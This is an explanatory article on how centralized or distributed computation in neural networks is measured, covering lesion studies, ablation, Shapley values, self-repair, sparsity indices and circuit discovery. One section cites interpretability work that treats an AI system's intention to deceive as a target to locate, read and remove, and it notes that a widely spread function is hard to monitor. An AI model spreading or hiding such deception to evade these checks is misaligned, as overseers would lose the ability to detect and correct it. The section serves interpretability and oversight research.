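# Centralized versus distributed processing in neural networks: how it is measured and whether the distinction is well defined

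## What does it mean to call a network's processing centralized or distributed?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another using many simple units working in parallel. For example, it might turn an encoded photograph into a label, or a stretch of text into a guess at the next word. Nobody writes the steps in between. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal settings until the outputs are right, and any division of labor among the units is a by-product of that adjustment. There is therefore no blueprint showing where a trained network does a given piece of work. The work may happen in a handful of places or in thousands, and there may or may not be a spot that everything passes through. "Centralized" and "distributed" are the everyday words for these possibilities, but they are less precise than they seem.

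### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which holds a single number called its activation. To compute it, the program multiplies the activation of each neuron feeding into it by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Neurons come in layers, each feeding the next. The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector, so a layer of three neurons with activations 0.2, 0 and 1.5 corresponds to the point (0.2, 0, 1.5) in a three-dimensional space. A direction in that space, meaning a fixed mixture of several neurons, can represent something that no single neuron represents.

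Most large language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keep a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head processing the word "it" may copy information from an earlier noun. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a small network of neurons that processes each token's vector separately. Ignoring some rescaling, the heads change a layer's input vector x to x′ = x + (the sum of their outputs), and the MLP block then changes x′ to x′ + MLP(x′). Some models have many alternative MLP blocks in a layer, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them.

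A component is whatever an analysis treats as one unit, such as a neuron, a head, an expert, a whole layer or a direction in the residual stream. A standard way to learn what a component does is to ablate it, which means removing or neutralizing it and seeing what changes. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) uses a simple form of ablation on an image classifier. The experimenters record the score that the network gives to an image's class, set the activation along one direction to zero, run the rest of the network again, and subtract the new score from the old. A larger drop means that the direction mattered more for that image.

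### Three questions under one pair of words

Lancaster University's glossary entry *Distributed representation* applies the term both to a single function spread across several regions of the nervous system and to a single region that takes part in several functions. Either can be true without the other, so the term is ambiguous. The word "centralized" adds a third idea, that of a hub.

It helps to consider three properties of a network's processing. Spread is how many components carry one computation and how evenly they share it. Separation is the degree to which different functions rely on different components. Convergence and broadcast refers to whether information from many sources passes through a small shared set of components or directions that many later components read. The sections that follow use this working division, which is not a standard taxonomy. Researchers mostly study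 these properties under other names, such as localist codes, modules, hubs, workspaces and circuits.

Different measures can give different answers for the same network, as a hypothetical network that averages 1,000 temperature readings shows. It has a thousand input neurons that hold one reading each, ten middle neurons that each add up a hundred readings, and a thousand output neurons that each add the ten subtotals and divide by 1,000. If the readings are similar, removing an input neuron lowers the average by about a thousandth and removing a middle neuron lowers it by about a tenth, so no single neuron has a large effect. Yet all the readings reach the output neurons through just ten of the network's 2,010 neurons. The computation can therefore be correctly described as distributed, based on the effect of removing neurons one at a time, or as centralized, based on the path the information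 takes.

A network can be localized and decentralized at the same time. Suppose it has a hundred input neurons and a hundred output neurons, and each input connects to its own output through a middle neuron that no other pair uses. Each function is localized because it sits in a single middle neuron, but the network as a whole is decentralized because the functions share nothing and there is no center.

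A much smaller network has just two middle neurons, holding the numbers x and y, and two outputs, x + y and x − y. Each output needs both neurons, so ablating either one spoils both results. Here the spread is tiny and the separation is nil, and there are no "many sources" for a hub to gather from. (Describe the same two neurons by the directions x + y and x − y instead, and the overlap vanishes; the choice of axes, or basis, will matter a good deal later.)

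A final example is a network made of two blocks of 500 neurons with no connections between them. One block estimates the pitch of a voice and the other estimates the brightness of a picture, and every neuron contributes equally within its block. Each computation is spread widely across its own block, but the two are completely separate. Destroying either block removes its estimate and leaves the other intact, a pattern neuropsychologists call a double dissociation.

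### Lashley's rats

The argument over whether processing is centralized or distributed began with research on brains. The American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats on mazes and other tasks, destroyed parts of their cortex, and tested what they could still do. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930), he reported that small lesions had either no effect or a temporary one. In some experiments, larger lesions caused memory loss that grew with the amount of tissue destroyed and hardly depended on where the damage was, a pattern known as the principle of mass action. The related principle of equipotentiality holds that any part of an area can do the work of the whole area.

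Lashley saw that the result allowed two readings. Either the cells specialized for a habit are scattered evenly through the cortex, or no cells are specialized for it. Under the first reading, processing is widely spread but still separated, since each habit could have its own cells. Under the second, there is no separation. Removing a patch of cortex would affect both arrangements in much the same way. Lashley still chose the second reading because when rats formed habits after an injury, their retention varied with the amount of working tissue left. He thought this could only mean that memory belongs to the total mass of tissue. That inference seems too strong, because if specialized cells were recruited evenly from the remaining cortex, their number would also fall in proportion to the damage.

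Whether the rat cortex looked distributed or localized also depended on the task. Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, collected 22 earlier measurements of the correlation between lesion size and performance. Thirteen were above 0.50, six were below 0.10, and only three were in between. The correlation was 0.86 for learning a maze with eight blind alleys, but there was none for pattern vision. For some tasks, the relation between a functional area and the ability was all-or-nothing.

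Lashley and Wiley's own experiment used 127 rats with lesions and 60 without. They compared average errors in an eight-alley maze between intact rats and rats whose damage fell mostly within one cortical field and covered about 16 percent of the cortex. Intact rats averaged 33 errors. Rats with damage to the motor, touch or visual field averaged between 154 and 173, and those with damage to the auditory field averaged 92. Damage to any of these fields increased errors, but not equally, and Lashley and Wiley called their data inconclusive on exact equipotentiality. One objection is that running a maze draws on sight, touch and movement together, so damage anywhere is bound to remove something useful. Their partial answer was that depriving a rat of a sense slows maze learning relatively little compared with destroying the cortical field for that sense.

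Lashley concluded in his 1950 paper that memories are distributed *within* functional areas of the cortex, according to the historical review *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001). This later position was more moderate than the slogan that memory is everywhere.

### From lesions to representations

The same two-level picture appears in the work that gave "distributed" its modern technical sense, *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). It contrasts local representations, in which each entity has its own computing element, with distributed ones, in which each entity is represented by a pattern of activity over many elements and each element helps represent many entities. This definition of a distributed representation combines two distinct properties, the spread of each entity over many elements and the lack of separation among the contents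 that share an element.

Hinton and colleagues' running example is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If "chimpanzee" and "gorilla" are similar patterns over the same units, changing the connections that chimpanzee activity uses also changes what the network will infer about gorillas, so it needs no separate mechanism for generalizing. But the fact about chimpanzees has no single location. Each connection helps to store many patterns, and when a pattern is inactive, the network holds only the connections that make it possible to re-create it. The network still has modules. It needs one group of units for whoever does the liking and a separate group for what they like, because otherwise the two patterns would interfere with each other. Hinton and colleagues described such representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale."

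This work belonged to a movement that called itself parallel distributed processing, or PDP, and the philosopher Tim van Gelder asked what "distributed" meant. His thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), observed that nobody had given a general and systematic answer. His paper "What is the 'D' in 'PDP'?" (1991) compared the existing notions, and the LibreTexts cognitive science chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarizes the result. A representation is extended if it uses many units for each item, and superposed on others if the same units also represent them. Being extended is too weak a criterion, because a mental image laid out across the visual cortex is extended, yet it would be odd to call it distributed in the connectionists' sense. Van Gelder therefore settled on superposition. He added that it comes in degrees and that measuring it depends on how one defines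 the resources used for representation.

Extension corresponds fairly well to spread, and superposition to a lack of separation. Neither addresses whether there is a hub. A better precedent for that question is Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which divided the mind into modules and central systems. Modules are fast, specialized systems, such as those for vision or parsing speech, that use little information beyond their own stores. Central systems determine what a person believes and can draw on anything the person knows. Fodor's "central" therefore describes a system's access to information and implies nothing about its size. A central system could spread over half the cortex.

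Fodor's modules also supported neuropsychologists' habit of inferring two localized functions from a double dissociation. The neuropsychologist Martha Farah objected in 1994 that this inference assumes a modular brain. According to LibreTexts, she built PDP networks that showed similarly selective deficits after local damage, and since such networks were distributed by definition, selective deficits could not prove localization. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone replied in 2005 that nobody had looked inside the networks to see whether they really were distributed. They trained a network on a logic problem, worked out what each of its 16 hidden units (those between input and output) did, and removed the units one at a time. The more local a unit's role, the more severe and specific the deficit after its removal. One small network cannot settle what happens in brains, but the reply is a good one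 because researchers had been calling a whole family of networks "distributed" when they should have tested each network.

Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, made the same complaint and counted the local codes in small three-layer networks they had trained to sort artificial patterns into ten classes. They classed a hidden neuron as a local code if its activations for one class did not overlap with its activations for the others. Usually between 0 and 10 percent of the hidden layer met this test, whereas PDP theory had led people to expect none.

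### Storing and computing

Gale and colleagues counted neurons that respond to only one class. A neuron's response shows what it represents, but not whether the network's answer depends on it. Distributed representation concerns how a network holds content, whereas distributed processing concerns how it produces a result. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, gave the classic picture of distributed processing, in which many simple units excite and inhibit one another. Processing consists of the formation of a pattern of activity through those interactions, with no unit controlling the process.

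*Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes where the information for a decision resides from where the computation happens. In an election, preferences are scattered across millions of voters, but a single commission counts the votes. In an idealized free market, the information is just as scattered, but the price comes out of many separate trades, with no central office computing it. The averaging network above resembles the election. Older models of memory have the opposite combination. One unit stands for each concept, so storage is local, but activating a concept sends activity to its neighbors, and the result depends on all of them. Hinton and colleagues admitted that such a system is hard to tell apart from one with distributed representations, because many units are active in both. The main difference they could name was that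 the local scheme has a single unit that serves as a handle for the concept.

The comparison with elections fails in one respect, because ballots and a counting office are separate objects, whereas a neural network's weights both store what it has learned and carry out the computation. An investigator therefore cannot divide the network into storage and processor and study each separately. Instead, recording activations while varying the inputs gives evidence about representation, and ablation gives evidence about processing.

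### What an interpreter can do with the answer

Interpretability researchers try to explain a trained network's behavior by its internal workings. One behavior they worry about is deception by an AI system, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use as their worked example in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*. They ask, among other things, whether the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive in particular parts of the system or throughout it, and what individual layers, units and attention heads contribute.

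If the intention to deceive sat in one component that did nothing else, an engineer could find it, read it while the model ran, and edit or delete it. If it were spread across ten thousand components, watching any one of them would be nearly useless, although a hub further along might still give a single place to read the total, as the ten middle neurons do in the averaging network. Deleting such a hub would also remove everything else that passes through it. And if the components behind deception also let the model work out what other people believe, removing them would remove that ability too, however few they were. A function can therefore be read at one place if it is concentrated or passes through a hub, but removing it without damaging other functions requires that it be separate from them, and a network can meet either condition without the other.

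## How is the spread of a computation over components measured?

An analyst has to measure a function's spread to learn whether it sits in few enough components to be read or removed there. Every such measurement has two steps. The analyst scores each component by how much it contributes to the computation, then combines the scores into one index of how evenly the contributions are spread. Both steps involve many choices, and analysts who choose differently can disagree about whether the same network is distributed.

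### Weights, activations and ablations

The easiest way to estimate a neuron's contribution is to measure the size of its weights. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all close to zero can hardly affect anything, but large weights also do little if the neuron is rarely active. Weight size is a fair guide mainly in networks trained with a penalty on it. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, studied small networks that recognize handwritten digits. They compared the average size of each neuron's weights with its Shapley value, a more direct measure of contribution (explained below). In networks with up to about 50 hidden neurons and no penalty on weight size during training, the two were almost uncorrelated. When training included such a penalty, especially one that drives many weights to nearly zero, the correlation was high at every network size.

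Activation size has a matching weakness, because a neuron can be very active while later layers give it almost no weight. To account for both, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a neuron's average absolute activation by the length of its vector of outgoing weights. This product also stays the same when a neuron's incoming weights are scaled up and its outgoing weights are scaled down by the same factor, which leaves the network's function unchanged but would change a measure based on outgoing weights alone.

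Transformers allow another estimate of each component's contribution. At the last step, a language model turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a more probable token. Every head and MLP block adds to the residual stream, so if the analyst holds the final rescaling step fixed, each logit is a sum with one term per component. That term is the component's direct effect. It excludes any effect the component has through later components, so a head in an early layer may have no direct effect and still be indispensable.

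Ablation captures both routes. A component's single-ablation score is the network's performance with every component working minus its performance with only that component removed. The experimenter has to choose what replaces the component's output, and common choices are zero, its average output, and its output on some unrelated input (resample ablation). This choice can greatly change the score. In some of the networks that Sager and colleagues trained to do arithmetic, between 20 and 50 neurons became active on every input and only added a constant offset to the output scores. Setting these neurons to zero had large effects, as if they carried much of the computation, but replacing them with their average activation changed test accuracy by at most 0.003.

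### Two units and the Shapley value

A deeper problem with single ablation is that the units' scores may not add up to the network's performance, even with only two units. Suppose a network scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, and either unit is enough to make it work. Removing one unit changes nothing, so both units get a single-ablation score of 0, as if neither contributed to the network's performance of 1. If the network instead needs both units, removing either one makes it fail, so each gets a score of 1 and their contributions add up to 2, although the network's performance is still 1.

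The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, avoids both results. Imagine switching all the components off and then switching them on one at a time in some order. Each component gets credit for the change in performance at the moment it comes on. Its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

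φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders R of [ V(Pᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − V(Pᵢ(R)) ]

Here n is the number of components, n! is the number of orders, Pᵢ(R) is the set of components that are switched on before component i in the order R, and V(S) is the network's performance when only the components in S are working.

Two units, A and B, can be switched on in two orders. If either unit alone is enough, the first one switched on gets a credit of 1 and the second gets 0, so each averages 1/2 over the two orders. If both are needed, the second one switched on gets the full credit, and each again averages 1/2.

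The components' Shapley values add up to the difbetween performance with every component working and performance with none working. This is because the changes in performance as components are added one at a time sum to that difference in any order, so their averages over orders do too. Dixit and colleagues list this property (efficiency) with three others: interchangeable components get equal values, a component that never changes performance gets zero, and a component's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in each. The Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit that has all four properties.

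Both networks get the same pair of numbers, 1/2 and 1/2, even though one still works after losing either unit and the other fails if it loses either. That difference is what matters to an engineer worried about hardware faults, or about whether deleting a component will remove an unwanted behavior. A second calculation, V(A and B) − V(A) − V(B) + V(neither), distinguishes the networks. It equals −1 when either unit suffices and +1 when the network needs both, a contrast closely related to redundancy and synergy. Dixit and colleagues also point out that individual contributions cannot reveal such dependence, and they leave the analysis of pairs to future work.

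Single ablation can also give zeros for groups larger than a pair. If any six of ten units are enough, removing one does nothing, so all ten ablation scores are 0 while each Shapley value is 1/10. Every index of spread in common use divides by some total of the contributions, so all of them are undefined when every score is 0.

Calculating the Shapley value exactly for a network with 256 components would mean running it through 256! orders, which is infeasible, so analysts sample some orders at random. Each component is also added, on average, when about half of the others are missing. A large network in that state may produce nothing sensible, and it is odd to count how much a component improves a broken network toward its contribution to the working one.

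### Self-repair

Arrangements in which either unit suffices are not rare in trained networks, at least in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each layer, they computed the direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, and then the drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect, even though replacing a layer's output also disrupts the layers that depend on it, which should make the drop at least as large.

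To see why, they recomputed every layer's direct effect after each ablation. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. The late MLP blocks, which tend to push down the top answer's logit in the intact model, pushed it down less after the ablation. Together, these two changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit when the ablation was in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. McGrath and colleagues named the takeover by later attention layers the Hydra effect. Researchers studying a smaller model, GPT-2 Small, had earlier described something similar and suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages it to develop backups. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

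A small ablation effect can have different causes. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output y = x + f, where x is the component under study and f is the contribution of everything that responds to x. If f is zero when x is present and takes x's value when x is removed, the component has a backup. If f is always −x, a later component cancels x, and the output is zero whether or not x is present. Ablation gives x a score of 0 in both cases, even though x produces the intact network's output in the first case and has no net effect on it in the second.

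Real repairs combine reduced suppression with backup. *Copy Suppression* (2023) divides the credit for a repair among components. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Bob left the shop, Bob gave the keys to", and three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. The paper measures how much each later component c contributes before (x_c) and after (y_c) all three heads are ablated, and defines its share of the repair as (y_c − x_c) / Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ), where the sum runs over all the later components. Two heads that normally suppress the right name accounted for 39 percent of the repair between them, because they suppressed it less after the ablation. Other heads did little in the intact model and began to promote the right name only after the ablation, so they are backups in the ordinary sense.

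Removing whole layers is a crude intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow test. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. For the same head, the model might repair almost none of the loss on one token and overcorrect on another, giving the correct token a higher logit than it had before the removal.

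Part of the repair involves no other component at all. Before the final readout, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm in many models. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains gets larger. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change in the logit as

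Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δ(direct effect)

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2 percent rescaling masks more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 percent of self-repair to this rescaling, which is not evidence that other components share the head's function. The effect also depends on the form of ablation. For one head, on the tokens where it contributed most, the rescaling worked in the direction of repair in about 91 percent of cases with resample ablation and in every case with zero ablation.

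Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a missing one, makes three defensible measures of contribution disagree. Suppose head A does a job and head B is idle unless A is missing, in which case B does the job equally well. Direct effect assigns 1 to A and 0 to B, single ablation assigns 0 to both, and the Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each, even though B does nothing in normal operation. McGrath and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the layers that compensate when it is removed. I would not call either the direct effect or the effect of ablating both heads together *the* contribution, because they suit different purposes. The direct effect is useful for finding where the model does the job now, and ablating both heads is useful for stopping it.

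### From a list of contributions to one number

With contributions in hand, the analyst has to condense them. Write a₁, …, aₙ for their sizes, ignoring signs. Four indices are in common use:

- The entropy index is H / log n, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ and pᵢ is component i's share of the total. Dixit and colleagues compute the shares from squared contributions, pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σaⱼ². The index runs from 0 (one component does everything) to 1 (all contribute equally).
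- The participation ratio is (Σaᵢ)² / Σaᵢ². It runs from 1 to n and works as an effective number of components, since k equal contributors and no others give exactly k. Some authors divide it by n to get a fraction.
- The Hoyer score is (√n − Σaᵢ / √Σaᵢ²) / (√n − 1). It runs the other way, from 0 for equal contributions to 1 for a single contributor.
- The Gini index, familiar from statistics on income, sorts the contributions from smallest to largest and computes 1 − 2 Σ (a₍ₖ₎ / Σaᵢ) · (n − k + ½) / n, where a₍ₖ₎ is the kth smallest. Equal contributions give 0, and a single contributor gives 1 − 1/n.

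For eight components with contributions (8, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the sum is 15 and the sum of squares is 71, so the participation ratio is 225/71, or about 3.2 of 8. The entropy index is about 0.25 when computed from squared contributions, which looks highly concentrated. With unsquared shares of 8/15 and 1/15, it is 0.77, which looks rather distributed. The two values differ because squaring cuts the combined share of the seven small components from 47 percent to 10 percent.

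Comparisons between networks can also reverse. Suppose network A has the contributions above, and network B has four components that contribute equally and four that contribute nothing.

| Index | A: (8, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | B: (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy index, squared | 0.25 | 0.67 | A |
| Entropy index, unsquared | 0.77 | 0.67 | B |
| Participation ratio | 3.2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | A |
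| Hoyer score | 0.57 | 0.45 | A |
| Gini index | 0.41 | 0.50 | B |

The participation ratio and the Hoyer score agree here because the fraction inside the Hoyer formula is the square root of the participation ratio. For lists of the same length, the two measures always give the same ranking, though on different scales.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) compared fifteen measures of concentration for signal processing, where the same problem arises. It used six criteria, four of them from the economics of inequality. Concentration should fall when a large component gives some of its share to a smaller one, and when every component's contribution grows by the same amount. It should rise when one component's contribution grows without limit, and when a component that contributes nothing is added. It should stay the same when all contributions are multiplied by the same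 factor, and when the whole list is duplicated. Only the Gini index met all six criteria. The Hoyer score failed only the last, since it gives 1 to a list with one active component out of two, but 0.59 to the duplicated list, which has two active out of four.

That is a good reason to be careful with the Hoyer score when networks differ in size, but the Gini index is not the only measure that meets all six criteria. The participation ratio divided by n, which was not among the fifteen, meets them too. This is easy to check because it depends only on the ratio of the contributions' standard deviation to their mean. Yet it ranks A and B in the opposite order from the Gini index.

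The indices disagree because A is more concentrated in its largest component, while B has more idle components, and no single number can capture both facts. When the largest contributor is removed, A loses 53 percent of its total and B loses only 25 percent. When the four largest are removed, A loses 73 percent and B loses everything. If one network loses at least as large a share as another for every number of components removed, the participation ratio, the Hoyer score, the Gini index and the unsquared entropy index all agree on which is more concentrated. Publishing the whole curve of losses lets readers compare the networks without relying on an index.

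### The top forty neurons and one costly expert

Dixit and colleagues applied both steps to networks trained on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Each network had one hidden layer, with 200 neurons in the main experiment. They trained the networks with an L1 penalty (on the sum of the absolute weights), an L2 penalty (on the sum of the squared weights), or no penalty. They repeated each version ten times and estimated every hidden neuron's Shapley value for accuracy. All the networks classified more than 90 percent of the digits correctly.

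Removing the 40 neurons with the highest values reduced the penalized networks to guessing, with the stronger effect under L1, while the unpenalized networks still classified about half of the digits correctly. Removing the other 160 neurons instead did not reduce the penalized networks' accuracy and only slightly reduced that of the unpenalized ones. Either group of neurons in an unpenalized network can therefore classify many of the digits without the other, so part of what looks like an evenly spread computation is duplication.

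The entropy index agreed with the removal results. It was higher without a penalty at every layer size, and higher for recognizing a 9 than for recognizing a 1, which is nearly a straight line. The index also fell in all the networks as the hidden layer grew, but this doesn't necessarily mean that fewer neurons contributed, because the index depends on layer size. Twenty equal contributors give an index of 0.77 in a layer of 50 and 0.57 in a layer of 200. Because the index squares each neuron's Shapley value, a negative contribution also counts toward the spread just as a positive one does. Some neurons in the unpenalized networks had negative values for certain digits, meaning that they made recognition worse.

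The same study scaled the method up to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 experts, eight in each of its 32 layers. For each token, the router picks two experts per layer. Dixit and colleagues tested the model on arithmetic with large numbers, identifying the language of a sentence, and naming capital cities. They sampled 1,000 orders of the 256 experts, which took almost nine days on one high-end graphics processor.

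A single expert near the input stood out on every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16 points from 87.8 percent, whereas removing the seven other experts in its layer made no significant difference. On a separate set of school math problems, the intact model scored about 65 percent. Removing the 70 experts that had contributed least to arithmetic lowered that score by 14 points. Removing one of the highest contributors lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

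These removals are better evidence of concentration than the Shapley values alone, because they test the ranking on problems that were not used to compute it. They do not show that 40 experts are enough to do the math. Removing the 70 experts that the model could largely do without left 186 in place. Besides the essential 40, these include 146 experts whose joint importance the experiment did not test.

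### One algorithm on 154 neurons or 254

Sager and colleagues tested whether a network concentrates its computation because the task requires it. They used addition modulo 31, which works like addition on a clock with 31 hours, so 20 + 15 = 4. Small networks can learn this task by grokking, which means they first memorize the training examples and only much later, suddenly, begin to answer new ones correctly. Researchers understand the resulting algorithm unusually well. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, at several frequencies, and adds the angles.

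Sager and colleagues' networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. They measured each neuron's contribution by the length of its outgoing weight vector and computed the participation ratio for the first hidden layer. Ordinary training with the Adam optimizer gave about 154 effective neurons, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused.

During training, each neuron receives a gradient, a signal that indicates how its incoming weights should change to reduce the error. Some neurons get much stronger gradients than others. The experimenters then made one change to training, rescaling the gradients to equal strength while keeping the direction of each. The effective number of neurons rose to 254 of 256, and test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent. The gap was far larger in layers of 2,048 neurons, with 332 effective neurons under ordinary training and 2,046 under the modified version.

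The cause is the competition in each neuron between its learning signal and weight decay, a steady pull of all weights toward zero that training usually includes. A neuron with a strong signal withstands the decay, while one with a weak signal shrinks until it has little effect. Two controls support this account. Adjusting only each neuron's decay to match its signal gave a participation ratio of 0.993 as a fraction of the layer. Equalizing the signals while scaling the decay along with them gave 0.574, about the same as ordinary training. Of eight other optimizers, only Nero normalizes each neuron's signal separately. It gave a fraction of 0.986, while the other seven gave concentrated networks, with fractions between 0.47 and 0.61.

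Outgoing weights are a weak measure of contribution, for the reasons given earlier, so Sager and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other measures. The fraction rose from 0.34 to 0.81 (roughly 88 to 208 effective neurons) with activation-weighted contributions, and from 0.42 to 0.80 (roughly 108 to 205) with single ablations. The direction of the change is therefore solid, but the absolute counts depend on the measure. An ordinary network has roughly 154 effective neurons by outgoing weights, 108 by single ablations and 88 by activation-weighted contributions.

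It is safer to say that the ordinary and modified networks learn the same kind of algorithm than that they learn the same algorithm. The angle-adding formula, fitted to either kind of network, classifies every held-out pair correctly by itself, and tests for a known rival algorithm were negative. But the formula explains only 57 percent of the variance in the ordinary network's output scores and 42 percent in the modified one's. The modified network also uses more frequencies. When only the six strongest are kept, accuracy is 86 percent in the ordinary network and 69 percent in the modified one. The strongest evidence that the spread can change independently of what the network has learned comes from a different run, in which the experimenters switched an already grokked network to equalized signals. The participation fraction rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 passes through the data,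 and test accuracy stayed above 98 percent throughout.

Spreading the computation out made the network less vulnerable to losing its most important neurons. When the experimenters removed neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal hurt performance most, the ordinary network fell below 50 percent accuracy after 23 removals and the distributed one after 61. The ordinary network's more concentrated computation was an advantage when the smallest neurons were removed first. It kept 90 percent accuracy until 62 percent of its neurons were gone, while the distributed network did so only until 20 percent were gone. The ordinary network also learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,540 for the distributed one, largely because it could use its idle neurons.

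The effect also appeared beyond the toy problem of modular addition, in a language model with 30 million parameters. Under Adam with an L2 penalty, 24 percent of the model's MLP neurons were nearly unused, and balancing each neuron's decay reduced this to 1.3 percent. With AdamW, a common variant that applies the decay separately from the learning signal, the share was 0.9 percent. A compact mechanism in a trained network may therefore result as much from the optimizer's settings as from the requirements of the task.

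### Ten thousand directions in a vision network

The studies described so far measured contributions to a network's output. The same indices can also describe how a network encodes a feature, which concerns representation rather than processing. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, used them this way on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier whose next-to-last layer has 2,048 neurons. With a method that reconstructs the layer's activations from a limited set of patterns, they extracted 10,000 directions that respond to things such as sky, watermarks or insect legs. They then computed a Hoyer score for each direction from how much each neuron contributes to it.

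The scores varied widely even within one layer of one network, so the layer could not be classed as simply local or distributed. Some features had Hoyer scores near 1, meaning that a single neuron encoded them almost alone, and others were spread over many neurons. Fel and colleagues found no clear relation between a feature's score and its complexity, which they measured by how late in the network a simple decoder could read the feature out.

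The Hoyer score is easy to misread because a feature with a high score can still be spread over many neurons. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a participation ratio of about 535, and a score of 0.9 still corresponds to about 29 neurons. The scores also depend on the extraction method, which allowed only positive mixtures. Fel and colleagues note that other methods may yield features with different properties.

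They also tested redundancy by masking 10, 50 or 90 percent of the layer's neurons and checking how well the remaining activity still matched each feature. Complex features were less redundant than simple ones. Complexity had no clear relation to the Hoyer score, so the number of neurons that make up a feature's direction is evidently separate from the number an experimenter can mask before the remaining activity stops matching the feature.

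In a further experiment, most of the complex features individually mattered little to the classifier's decisions, but removing more and more of them noticeably reduced its accuracy. An index that squares each contribution gives almost no weight to a large group of small contributors like these, so it can make a computation look concentrated even when the network depends on the group.

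## How many components does one ability of a language model need?

Researchers use two kinds of experiment to estimate how many components one ability of a language model needs. In the first, they keep a set of components, neutralize everything else and check whether the ability survives, which shows how many components are enough. In the second, they remove components from the intact model until the ability fails, which shows how few removals break it. The two numbers can be very different. If an ability needs all of a particular hundred components, the first number is a hundred and the second is one.

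### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces a chosen behavior when the rest of the model is neutralized. Researchers usually look for one as follows:

1. They choose a behavior with a checkable answer and write many prompts that call for it.
2. They pair each prompt with a contrast prompt that is as similar as possible but has a different answer.
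3. They run the model on both prompts and store the activations. They then rerun the original prompt, replacing one component's activation with its value from the contrast run. This is called activation patching, and the change in the output shows how much the component contributes to telling the two prompts apart.
4. They rank the components, or the connections between them, by the size of this effect.
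5. They keep the highest-ranked ones, neutralize the others, and look for the smallest set that still produces the behavior.

Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit reproduces. A common definition is

F(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m(C) is the score when only the circuit C works normally, m(M) is the whole model's score, and m(∅) is the score when every component is neutralized. A circuit is minimal, for a given target, if removing any one of its components takes its faithfulness below the target. A minimal circuit isn't always the smallest one. If component A can do a job alone, and B and C can do it together, then B and C form a minimal circuit even though A alone is smaller.

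### Circuit size as a curve

The number of components in a circuit depends on the faithfulness required of it. In an invented example, suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and the contrast prompt, "The key to the cabinet", with "is". The score is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". It is +4 in the intact model and −4 when every component has its activation from the contrast prompt. Keeping only the most important component at its original activation gives a score of 0, which means the two verbs are equally likely. Keeping the top three gives 2.4, the top ten 3.2, and the top forty 3.8. These circuits have a faithfulness of 50, 80, 90 and 97.5 percent, so the ability needs one, three, ten or forty components, depending on the target.

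Now suppose the experimenter replaces the missing activations with zeros instead of activations from the contrast prompt. Suppose also that five other components carry the information that a verb comes next. The contrast prompt's activations preserved this information because both prompts share it, but zeros erase it, so every circuit now needs those five components too. A third change is to add harder prompts, such as "The keys that the guard lost", which might require components that keep track of a noun across a clause.

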